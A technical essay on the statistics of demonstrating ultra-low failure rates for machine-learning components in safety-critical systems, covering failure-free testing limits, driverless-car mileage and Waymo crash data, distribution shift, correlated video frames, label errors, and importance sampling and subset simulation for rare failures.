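A stronger prior belief would help, so Littlewood and Strigini asked what could justify one. A developer's record is weak evidence, because if a method has produced an ultra-reliable system in all of *n* previous projects, an observer without other knowledge should expect it to succeed again with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is only 92% after ten successes. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. Combining such evidence with testing raises confidence, but by much less than is required. In their example, an observer who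 needs a median time to failure of a million hours and can test for only 1,000 has to believe almost from the start that the system meets the target.

### Replies to the 1993 papers

Computers are now much faster, and testers can run software on many machines at once. A trillion frames would take 3,400 years in real time but about four months on 10,000 machines that each process 10 frames a second. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in their review of the debate, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that this has moved the limits of what testing can show. They add that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment works and whether testers can tell right outputs from wrong ones.

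For an image classifier, someone also has to collect and label the trillion frames. Testers can recheck each image on which the classifier and the label disagree, but they will miss errors that the classifier and the labellers share. If there is one such error per million images, no amount of testing against these labels can establish an RER of 10⁻⁹.

The limit in the 1993 argument depends on the system, the available evidence and the testing budget. Littlewood and Strigini reject the common reading that it is a fixed failure probability, such as 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand. A protection system with a few lines of code and rare demands may allow much stronger claims than air traffic control software.

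Some engineers conclude from the same argument that the field should drop probabilities for design faults altogether and rely on better engineering practice. Others argue that since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹, regulators are right to certify systems without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply to both groups that deciding which practices work depends on how often the resulting systems fail. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at its strictest level, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to show this way.

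A more constructive reply is to change the design of the system. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood combine a highly reliable channel A with a second channel B, without having to measure how often the two fail together. B must be simple enough that it may contain no faults at all. The system fails only if A fails and B contains a fault, so the failure probability is at most the product of those two probabilities. If A fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs and B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the product is 1 in 10 million. A neural network could serve as A but hardly as B, because no realistic network is free of errors.

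The 1993 papers are right about what failure-free testing can show on its own, and faster computers do not change the formula. The replies show that a safety argument can establish more if it adds knowledge about the system's structure. A later section covers methods that need fewer samples.

### How many miles for a driverless car?

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to whole cars. They used the 2013 rates for human drivers in the United States as benchmarks. The table gives the miles that driverless cars would need to drive, at 95% confidence.

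| | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a rate 20% below the benchmark | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles come from the rule of three (3 divided by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far. The distances in the last row are long enough for an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% better, if they really are. For deaths, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance of showing this.

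Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, called such time spans silly because they assume only 100 cars. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the calculation concerns whether to allow such a fleet in the first place. Similarly, aviation regulators can see that most large airliners have had few accidents, but when they certify a new type, they still have to judge whether it will be as safe.

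### What Waymo's mileage shows

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. This doesn't show that the cars cause or suffer fewer deaths than human drivers, because Kalra and Paddock's figure requires miles without a single death, and at least two crashes involving an empty Waymo were fatal. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla hit a stopped Waymo in San Francisco (Humanoid Liability, *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*). In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian, and another vehicle then struck and killed the rider (Boing Boing, *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona*, 2025).

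With two fatal crashes, the upper bound is 6.3 divided by 271.3 million miles, or 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human benchmark of 1.09. With no fatal crashes, the bound would have been 1.10, still just above the benchmark. The record does not show whether the cars are better or worse than human drivers, because two crashes are also compatible with rates as low as about 0.1 per 100 million miles.

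In both accounts, the Waymo was the vehicle that was hit. Analysts could exclude such crashes, but they would then also have to exclude blameless human drivers from the benchmark. The national death rate is a poor comparison anyway because it includes motorways and country roads, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on city streets.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo's figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where average human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58. The upper bound for 3 events is 0.029 per million miles, against a benchmark of 0.21, so a reduction of at least 86% is well supported if the benchmark is right. The count may miss some cases, because Waymo needs a police report to classify them. For crashes with any injury, the reduction is 82%.

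The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) independently found a similar reduction. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that, over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. These results apply to the places and conditions where the cars drove. For instance, Waymo's data include almost no snow, and Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see the restriction to pre-mapped urban roads as a limitation.

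Testers can learn little about any single component from crash records. Among 45 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off. Conversely, a camera's classifier may often be certain and wrong without causing a crash, because another sensor detects the object or the car has enough room to avoid a collision. To measure the classifier's RER, testers need its individual predictions and the correct answers.

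The mileage also comes from more than one version of the software, since Waymo assesses each new release before using it. Strigini points out that the standard calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way it is used changes, and that this assumption is normally false.

Even under ideal assumptions, the record would not show that the hourly target used above is met. At an average of 25 miles per hour, 271.3 million miles take about 11 million hours. If a single unchanged classifier had driven all those miles without causing one dangerous failure, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate would be 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly three times the target of 10⁻⁷.

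## What if the test inputs do not resemble the inputs met in use?

An upper confidence bound accounts only for random variation in which inputs were sampled. It assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the operating distribution and labelled correctly, but real test sets often violate these assumptions. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* therefore treats doubts about the validity of the evidence as a higher level of uncertainty than any a confidence interval can express.

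Suppose 95% of a component's inputs in actual use show clear weather and 5% show fog. Its remaining error rate (RER) is 0.02% in clear weather and 1% in fog. The true RER is then

$$0.95 \times 0.02\% + 0.05 \times 1\% = 0.069\%$$

Fog causes nearly three quarters of the certain errors, so the test result depends heavily on the mix of conditions, as in the earlier example with rain:

| Share of fog in the test set | Measured RER, on average |
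|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03% |
| 5%, as in use | 0.069% |
| 50% | 0.51% |

Developers who collect most of their images on sunny days would measure less than half the true rate, and testers who seek out bad weather would measure seven times it. Collecting more images with the same mix of weather does not help. With a million test images, 1% of them in fog, the 95% upper bound on the RER would be about 0.033%. The test would then appear to prove that the RER is below a figure that is less than half its true value.

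### Reweighting by condition

If testers know the weather in each image, they can measure the RER separately for each condition *s* and weight it by that condition's share of actual use, *w*ₛ:

$$\text{RER} = \sum_s w_s \cdot \text{RER}_s$$

All three test sets then give 0.069% on average.

Reweighting cannot make up for missing data. A test set of 10,000 images with 1% fog has only 100 foggy images, on which the component makes one certain error on average. There is a 37% chance that it makes none, in which case the reweighted RER is only about 0.019%. If it makes one, the upper bound on its RER in fog is 4.7%, so fog could contribute up to 0.24 percentage points to the overall RER. The weights can also be wrong. If fog makes up 10% of use instead of 5%, the true RER is 0.118%.

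The conditions also have to be narrow. "Fog" includes thin mist and fog that hides everything beyond 30 metres, so a test set of mostly mist would give too low a failure rate for fog. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing conditions until the failure rate is likely to be the same for all inputs within each one. He admits that testers can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, but argues that a rough division is better than none.

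Even if the average failure rate is correct, the rate for one group may be unacceptable. In one of Wiesbrock's examples, a train's obstacle detector is allowed to miss a person in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It misses people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is about 1 in 100 million, although the detector is 200 times as likely to miss a person with dark skin. The requirement therefore has to apply to each group separately.

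### Where the weights come from

Ten features with four values each give more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to estimate the frequency of each by hand. Wiesbrock's 2026 proposal, the probabilistically extended ontology, is meant to make this manageable. An ontology is a structured description of what can occur in the operational domain. For an automatic train, this includes the shape of the track, the signals and the weather. Wiesbrock adds a probability to each combination of features. Engineers specify only how often each individual value occurs and simple functions that describe dependencies. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations.

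Dependencies between conditions can matter a great deal. Suppose fog is present in 5% of driving and darkness in 30%. Foggy nights then make up 1.5% of driving if the two are independent, but 5% if fog occurs only at night. A component that does badly on foggy nights would make more than three times as many errors there in the second case as in the first.

Testers can use the model to draw new test cases in realistic proportions or to reweight old results. By contrast, combinatorial testing, a common method for ordinary software, selects combinations without regard to how often they occur. Wiesbrock reports that even rough models of the frequencies did considerably better in his earlier experiments. The model also makes assumptions about the operational domain explicit, so others can check them against traffic or weather statistics. Testers still have to estimate the frequencies, which is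 hardest for the rare combinations that may matter most.

Another way to get the weights is to record actual use. Herd and colleagues suggest running the component in shadow mode, in which it processes real inputs but does not affect safety. The condition at a given moment may be uncertain, so their method splits each observation between the possible conditions. If fog is 60% likely, a failure counts as 0.6 of a failure in fog and 0.4 of a failure in clear weather. This uses all the data but blurs the difference between the conditions, because part of a failure that happened in fog can count towards the rate for clear weather.

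### Conditions nobody tested

If snow makes up 0.1% of use and the test set contains none, the weighted sum has a weight for snow but no failure rate. If the component is certain and wrong on every snowy image, snow adds 0.1 percentage points to the RER, more than clear weather and fog together. The threshold may not prevent this, because confidence scores often stay high on unfamiliar images. To show an RER below one in a million by testing alone, the developers would have to ensure that all untested conditions together make up less than one in a million inputs.

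Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, build this worst case into the calculation. They divide inputs into those inside and those outside the component's intended scope:

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; p\,(1-o) + o$$

Here *p* is the upper confidence bound from a test inside the scope, and *o* is the probability that an input lies outside it. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the scope, so the formula assumes the component fails on all such inputs.

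Their example is a component that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. It fails when it misses a sign and gives no warning that it may be wrong, so the target is in effect an RER of at most 0.2% for missed stop signs, at a confidence level of 99.99%. If the component never leaves its scope, it passes the test by missing fewer than 149 of 100,000 images of stop signs.

However, the car may cross the border into France, or Germany may change the design of its signs. If 0.05% of inputs are outside the scope, the upper bound from the test must be at most

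$$\frac{0.002 - 0.0005}{1 - 0.0005} \approx 0.15\%$$

This allows only about 106 misses. The assumption behind it is very pessimistic, because French stop signs are also red octagons with the word STOP. Developers could avoid the penalty by testing in France and including French roads in the scope.

The figure of 0.05% has to come from fleet data and expert judgement. Kläs and colleagues note that statistics alone are usually not enough to derive it, and that it rises over time as signs and traffic change. Some measures can reduce it by a known amount. If half of the out-of-scope inputs come from cars outside Germany and satellite positioning detects 99% of these, the undetected share falls to about 0.025%. Kläs and colleagues also recommend software that detects unfamiliar images, but only as a last line of defence. They question including it in the calculation, because there is no representative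 set of out-of-scope images for measuring its detection rate.

They treat warnings as a separate factor. In their example, the component misses about 200 signs and gives a warning for 85 of them. That share is 42.5%, but its lower confidence bound is 30%. Multiplying the upper bound on all misses by the remaining 70% gives an upper bound of 0.18% for misses without a warning. Counting only the 115 misses without a warning, as the RER does, is simpler and gives a slightly lower upper bound of 0.16%.

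### Correcting accuracy while the system is in use

Instead of assuming the worst about unfamiliar inputs, developers can try to estimate how often they occur and how accurate the component is on them. Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, do this with a detector that flags unfamiliar images. The detector makes mistakes, so they correct the share of flagged images, *t*, for its detection rate *d* and its false-alarm rate *f*:

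$$q = \frac{t-f}{d-f}$$

The result, *q*, is the estimated share of unfamiliar images. One of their networks classifies animals in wildlife-camera photographs, with 91% accuracy on images from familiar cameras and 31% on images from other cameras. Suppose a detector with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 12% of the images. Then *q* is 8.2%, and the estimated accuracy is 0.918 × 91% + 0.082 × 31%, or about 86%. The method needs no labels for the images met in use.

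On five datasets, the estimates were typically wrong by 1 to 10 percentage points. When unfamiliar images were common, the method often did far better than assuming that accuracy stays the same. It usually did no better when such images were rare.

Even an error of 1 percentage point is more than 14 times an RER of 0.069%. The detector's false alarms would make the problem worse. If only 0.1% of images are unfamiliar, the detector above flags about 5.1%, nearly all of them false alarms. Underestimating its false-alarm rate by 0.1 percentage points would then more than double the estimate of *q*.

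The method also needs a sample of unfamiliar images that resembles those met in use. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues found that this resemblance matters. In a test on images of bowel polyps, accuracy was 71% to 74% on data from two other sources but only 33% on data from a third. The method can warn operators that conditions have changed a lot, but it cannot show that an RER is very low.

### Frames from the same video clip

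A test set can have the right mix of conditions and still contain much less information than its size suggests. Consecutive video frames show nearly the same scene, so a component that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. If the *N* test inputs come in groups of *m*, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent inputs is approximately

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

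For 10,000 frames from 100 clips of 100 frames each, with a correlation of 0.2, the denominator is 20.8, so the frames are equivalent to about 480 independent ones. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives a medical example in which 600 segments of brain recordings, 20 per person, are equivalent to only 48 independent ones at a correlation of 0.6. It recommends using the number of groups as the main measure of sample size, because the correlation is rarely known precisely.

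The formula describes how much an average varies. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that putting the effective number into a binomial bound is only a rule of thumb, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the failure rate itself varies from group to group. The choice makes a large difference if the component gets through all 10,000 frames without a certain error:

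| Assumption | 95% upper bound on the RER |
|---|---|
| All frames are independent | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial model with a correlation of 0.2 | 0.22% |
| 480 independent frames | 0.62% |
| Only the 100 clips are independent | 3.0% |

The last bound requires no estimate of the correlation. With no failures in 100 clips, at most 3% of clips contain a failure, and if all clips are equally long, at most 3% of frames do. Anyone who needs a smaller bound for a safety argument has to justify the correlation they assume. Testers can learn more from the same labelling budget by taking a few frames from each of many clips.

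The correlation in the formula must be between certain errors, not between confidence scores. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) simulates scores in groups of four. Within a group, the scores have a correlation of 0.20, but the correlation of whether they exceed a high threshold is only 0.08. As a result, 200 measurements are equivalent to 161 independent ones, not the 125 that the score correlation would give. The simulation uses a smooth statistical model of dependence, but in a real video, a reflection that stays in view could cause a long run of certain errors and a much higher correlation.

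If the test does produce errors, testers can estimate the effect of grouping from the data. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for errors occurring in the same groups. With 10 certain errors in the 10,000 frames, the measured RER is 0.1%. Its standard error is about 0.03 percentage points if the errors are in 10 different clips, but 0.10 if they are all in one. With no errors, the formula gives a standard error of zero, so it cannot replace an upper bound.

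### Wrong labels

Testers count errors by comparing predictions with labels, but labels in widely used test sets are wrong far more often than a safe component would make certain errors. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that showed no object from any of the 1,000 classes.

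Missing labels are the main flaw in object detection datasets. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had experts search images from four datasets for objects that were unlabelled in the original data and for objects that were still unlabelled after many annotators had carefully relabelled the images.

| Dataset | Visible objects without an original label | Still missing after relabelling |
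|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 11.1% | 3.8% |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Pascal VOC (everyday scenes) | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 41.5% | 11.6% |

The figure for KITTI is high partly because it includes areas that the original labellers had marked as "don't care". Many of the missing objects were small or partly hidden. Among objects at least 40 pixels high that annotators were confident about, missing labels amounted to 2.4% of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even these rates are far above an RER of 0.069%.

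Wrong labels can raise or lower the measured RER. Suppose a component makes 20 certain errors on 10,000 images, and 100 other images have wrong labels. If the component is certain and right on 90 of those 100, the test counts 110 errors, and the measured RER is 1.1% instead of 0.2%. Rechecking the images where the component and the label disagree would correct this.

Such a recheck misses errors that the component and the label share, and these bias the result in the opposite direction. The ImageNet figures show that these errors are common. The published accuracies for different groups of images imply that EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, gave the same wrong answer as the old label on at least 1,370 images, or nearly 3%. Its overall accuracy is almost the same with the old labels (91.33%) as with the new ones (91.38%), even though the old labels counted all these errors as correct.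 In object detection, a pedestrian whom both the labeller and the detector overlook does not appear in the results.

Kläs and colleagues therefore assume that every wrong label hides a failure, and add the share of wrong labels to the upper bound from the test. They argue that images that are hard to label are often hard for the component too. Even a small share of wrong labels makes their stop-sign test much stricter:

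| Assumption | Highest upper bound allowed | Misses allowed in 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| No out-of-scope inputs or wrong labels | 0.20% | fewer than 149 |
| 0.05% of inputs out of scope | 0.15% | about 106 |
| 0.1% of labels wrong | 0.10% | fewer than 64 |
| Both | 0.05% | about 25 |

If the share of wrong labels exceeds the limit on the RER, no test result can show that the component meets the limit. With the original ImageNet labels, this method could never show an RER below 12%.

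To show that at most 0.1% of labels are wrong, experts would have to check 3,000 randomly chosen labels without finding a mistake, by the rule of three, and they might overlook some. In RVL-CDIP, a collection of scanned documents, an earlier sample had put the share of wrong labels at 8.1%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that a full review of the training documents found 8.97%, a difference larger than chance would explain. One possible reason is that reviewers notice some mistakes only after seeing many similar documents. Software can find some of the wrong labels, but *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, 2025) found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of label errors in object detection data.

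### Discounting a measured rate

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) propose a way to combine several doubts about a measurement into one cautious figure. They apply it to the highway pilot's sign classifier mentioned earlier, which recognises 470 of 480 construction signs, a recall of 98%.

Their method uses subjective logic, which describes a claim by three numbers that add up to 1, namely belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*. For *r* successes and *s* failures, these are

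$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

For the construction signs, the three numbers are 0.975, 0.021 and 0.004. They correspond to a probability distribution for the true recall, and Herd and Burton use the lower end of its 95% interval as a cautious estimate. This allowance for sample size lowers the estimated recall from 98% to 95.6%.

The method then discounts the result for other weaknesses. It multiplies both *b* and *d* by *B*, the belief in the quality of the evidence, and adds the amount removed to *u*. The discount for calibration uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). The score is 0.004 for the construction signs, and the discount lowers the cautious estimate to 94%.

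The last discount is for data coverage, the share of all combinations of conditions that appear in the dataset. Herd and Burton assumed a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it. With coverage of 99.9% or more, the estimate stays at 94%. It falls to 91% when coverage is 99%, and to 70% when coverage is 90%. Their headline figure of "at most 94%" therefore includes practically no deduction for missing conditions.

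The calculation contains two mistakes. Herd and Burton give an uncertainty of 0.0002 for the calibration step, but their formula gives 2/482, or 0.0041. The printed value matches 2/12,631, so they apparently used all 12,629 test images instead of the 480 construction signs. The intervals they describe as 95% are also 99% intervals. The first mistake makes the estimate too high and the second makes it too low. With both corrected, the lower limit after the calibration step is 94.3%, so the published 94% is about right by coincidence.

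Calibration probably should not lower the estimate. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration can lead to misclassifications and so distort the recall, but the recall already includes every misclassification in the test. Rescaling all the confidence scores without changing any predicted class would leave the classifier finding the same 470 signs, although the Brier score would change. The same applies to an RER measured at a fixed threshold, because testers count the certain errors directly.

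The Brier score is also a poor measure of calibration here, because Herd and Burton calculated it only on images of construction signs. A classifier that labelled every image as a construction sign with 100% confidence would get a perfect score. The recall and the Brier score also come from the same images and network, so they are not independent evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), which also uses subjective logic, acknowledges that such overlap often violates its assumption of independence.

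The discount for coverage addresses a real gap, but it treats all combinations of conditions as equally important, however often they occur. When the measured failure rate is low, nearly all of the discounted figure can come from the assumed coverage rather than the test. For a component with 5 certain errors on 10,000 inputs, the measured RER is 0.05%. Assuming 99% coverage would raise the expected RER to about 0.56%, because the method counts half of the uncertainty as failures by default.

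In a later study, *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd and Heinemann (2026) correctly apply the basic formula to a detector that found 2,334 traffic cones and missed 106, which gives an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then add uncertainty for reasons such as doubts about the quality of the dataset, but they don't derive the added amount from a measurement.

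Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and incomplete. It covers only a few measures, all of them numerical, although much of the evidence in a safety argument is qualitative. It also includes doubts that increase uncertainty but leaves out evidence that could reduce it, such as good results in robustness tests. Most importantly, they say that the resulting distributions express subjective trust, and that further studies must show how well they match the actual statistical uncertainty. An engineer should therefore not read the 94% as a lower confidence bound on recall in use.

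## Can rare failures be estimated from fewer samples?

Plain sampling needs about 3 million labelled images with no certain errors to show that the remaining error rate (RER) is below one in a million. Other methods need far fewer because they add an assumption, for example about where the failures are or how the failure rate changes from one step to the next. If the assumption is wrong, the estimate can be much too low, and this often can't be detected from the data.

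### Importance sampling

With importance sampling, testers draw most of their inputs from conditions where they expect failures, then correct for having done so. Let *P* be the operating distribution and *Q* the distribution from which the testers actually draw. After *n* inputs, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F(x_i)\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

Here *F* is 1 if the input leads to a certain error and 0 otherwise. The ratio *P*/*Q* is the importance weight. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) notes that the method can greatly reduce chance variation if *Q* gives the failure regions a high probability.

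Suppose low sun shines straight into the camera in 1 of 10,000 images. The component makes a certain error on 10% of these images and on no others, so its RER is 1 in 100,000. The testers use 2,000 images, half from ordinary use and half with low sun.

1. A low-sun image has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002.
2. The component makes about 100 certain errors on the 1,000 low-sun images.
3. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, or 1 in 100,000.

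With 100 errors, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 10 million images to find that many.

The estimate is right on average only if *Q* can produce every input on which the component might fail in use, as *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) states formally. The ideal *Q* would produce only failing inputs, in the same proportions as they occur in use. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single sample would give the exact answer. But *Metamodel-based importance sampling for the simulation of rare events* (2011) points out that nobody can build this *Q*, because its formula contains the failure rate being estimated.

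*Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a civil engineering paper, estimates how likely a slope of uneven soil is to slide. In 1,000 plain simulation runs, the slope failed once, giving an interval of 0.18 to 5.6 failures per 1,000. Importance sampling needed only 300 runs to give an estimate of 0.91 per 1,000, with an interval of 0.65 to 1.2. When stability was calculated with Bishop's method instead, importance sampling gave only 0.11 per 1,000, even though Bishop's safety factors were typically only 4% higher than those of a detailed reference simulation. The narrow interval covers only the randomness of sampling, so a small flaw in a simulator can matter far more than the number of runs.

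### When the sampler misses a failure region

Suppose the component in the low-sun example also makes certain errors on 5% of images with reflections on a wet road at night, and such images make up 1 in 1,000 of all images. The true RER is then 6 in 100,000. The testers don't know about the reflections, and their 1,000 ordinary images include only about one image with them.

The testers have a 95% chance of seeing no error from reflections. In that case, their estimate stays at 1 in 100,000, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in 100,000, although the true rate is six times as high. In the remaining 5% of cases, they usually find one such error. Because an ordinary image has a weight of 2, this error adds 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, which is then about 17 times the true rate. The estimates would average out to the true rate over many tests, but a single test almost never gives a value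 close to it.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) reports estimates that were both too low and too high for a language model that writes code. A failure was a program with a security flaw, and *Q* was a version of the model altered to write such programs often. On one task, direct counting put the failure rate at 1.2 in 10,000. Two importance-sampling estimates were about 60 and 80 times too low, and even the upper ends of their 95% intervals were about 40 and 50 times too low. None of the flawed programs found by direct counting had appeared among the altered model's failures. On another task, one estimate was 11 times too high because a rare failure had appeared once.

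A wider sampler is less likely to miss a failure region. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) uses a test problem with three failure regions, where an existing method tended to miss the third and gave biased estimates. A sampler with heavier tails, which draws unusual inputs more often, was more likely to find it. However, *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) warns that a sampler can be too wide and waste samples on irrelevant inputs.

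Testers can at least put an upper limit on the rate of other failures. If 1,000 ordinary images produce no unexpected error, then by the rule of three, other failures could still occur at a rate of up to 0.3%, which is 300 times the estimate in the example. Importance sampling is therefore a good way to measure known weaknesses for a safety argument, but it cannot show that there are no others.

### Subset simulation

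Subset simulation approaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. One in a million is the product of six factors of 0.1:

$$10^{-6} = 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$$

The procedure needs a score that measures how close an input is to causing a failure.

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the operating distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level so that the 100 highest-scoring inputs reach it.
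3. Make small random changes to these 100 inputs to generate 1,000 new ones. Reject every change that takes an input below the level, and accept the others with probabilities that keep the inputs in the proportions of the operating distribution.
4. Set the next level so that 100 of the new inputs reach it, and repeat until the level corresponds to an actual failure.
5. Multiply the shares of inputs that reached each level.

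Six steps of 1,000 inputs take 6,000 inputs in total. Plain sampling needs about 100/*p* inputs to estimate a failure rate *p* with a relative error of 10%, which is 100 million inputs when *p* is one in a million.

This comparison flatters subset simulation, because the two estimates are not equally precise. Each step has a relative error of about 9.5%, and over six steps this adds up to

$$\sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1{,}000}} \approx 23\%$$

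Plain sampling needs about 19 million inputs to reach an error of 23%. Subset simulation would need about 5,400 inputs per step, or 32,000 in total, to reach 10%. Its real error would be larger, because inputs generated by small changes resemble each other. Even so, it needs up to about 3,000 times fewer inputs than plain sampling for the same error.

The method can go wrong at the first level. If the top 100 inputs all show low sun, small changes may never produce wet roads at night, and the estimate would then leave out failures caused by reflections.

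### A score that leads towards "certain and wrong"

For a classifier with softmax scores, a natural choice is the highest score of any wrong class:

$$s(x) = \max_{j \ne y}\ \text{softmax}_j(x)$$

Here *y* is the correct class. If the threshold is above 0.5, a prediction is certain and incorrect exactly when *s* reaches the threshold, because two classes cannot both score above 0.5. For a threshold of 0.9, the levels might be 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. As the level rises, the component would classify the inputs correctly at first, then doubtfully, and then wrongly with growing confidence.

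*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a similar score for language models. The score is the margin by which the model's raw output for a target word (strictly, a token) exceeds its highest raw output for any other.

The score has two weaknesses for images. Computing it requires knowing the correct class of every generated image, which is possible in a simulator or after tiny changes to a labelled photograph, but not in general. It also works only if the network's confidence in the wrong class rises gradually. A network may confidently misclassify an unfamiliar object even if it had low confidence in the wrong class on similar-looking inputs.

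In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn the score from data. They train an image encoder to map failures close together and away from normal inputs. A "ruler" then measures how close a new input is to the failures. This avoids designing a score by hand, but it requires known failures, and testers of a very reliable component may not have any.

In the vision experiment, Wang and colleagues added random disturbances to MNIST images of handwritten digits and estimated how often the network's prediction changed. The reference value for each image came from a million disturbances. The table shows the results for 100 images that were not used to choose the rulers.

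| Method | Average estimate | Mean absolute error (percentage points) | Runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.403% | | |
| SCARCE, five best rulers | 0.402% to 0.403% | 0.0011 to 0.0015 | 661,000 to 715,000 |
| Traditional subset simulation | 0.964% | 0.572 | 447,000 |

SCARCE's error was about 400 to 500 times smaller. Wang and colleagues attribute the traditional method's overestimate to an intermediate threshold that was too loose.

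The experiment shows that the method is accurate, but not that it needs fewer samples to estimate rare failures. A failure rate of 0.4% is not very rare, and 25,000 plain random samples would estimate it to within about 10% of its true value. The experiment also counted every changed prediction as a failure, whatever the model's confidence, rather than only confident errors.

SCARCE provides a mathematically guaranteed lower bound on the true failure rate, but a safety argument needs an upper bound. With a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the estimate is at most 1/*δ* times the true rate. For *δ* = 5%, an estimate of one in a million means, with at least 95% confidence, that the true rate is at least one in 20 million.

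### Dividing the input space into cells

The MNIST experiment measured failures near individual images. To get a failure rate for actual use, someone has to combine many such local results. Dong and colleagues do this by dividing the input space into *m* small cells:

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Op*ᵢ* is the probability that the next input falls into cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the failure rate in that cell. The formula resembles the earlier reweighting by weather, but here the cells are so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct class. The method has four steps.

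1. Measure the smallest distance between two data points with different labels, and make the cells smaller than that.
2. Estimate each Op*ᵢ* from the density of the collected data.
3. Sample inputs inside each cell and count the errors. If a cell contains data points from different classes, set its failure rate to 100%.
4. Add up the weighted failure rates and compute an upper bound.

Many cells contain no data, so nobody knows their correct class. Dong and colleagues assign each of these cells a class by majority vote over the classifier's own predictions in the cell. They tested the method on points in a square, each belonging to one of the classes.

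| Dataset | Cells | Error rate on test data | Cell-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Sparse data | 62,500 | 8.00% | 0.83% |
| Dense data | 250,000 | 0.79% | 0.52% |

Dong and colleagues attribute the lower estimates to the classifiers' robustness. However, they also assume the data represent actual use, in which case both columns measure the same quantity and should roughly agree. The majority vote is a more likely cause, because a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as correct. The gap is smallest for the dense dataset, which fits this explanation.

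The upper bounds are questionable too. For the main example, the published bound of 0.49% is the mean plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, but the formula uses the square root of the variance. If the listed number really is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%.

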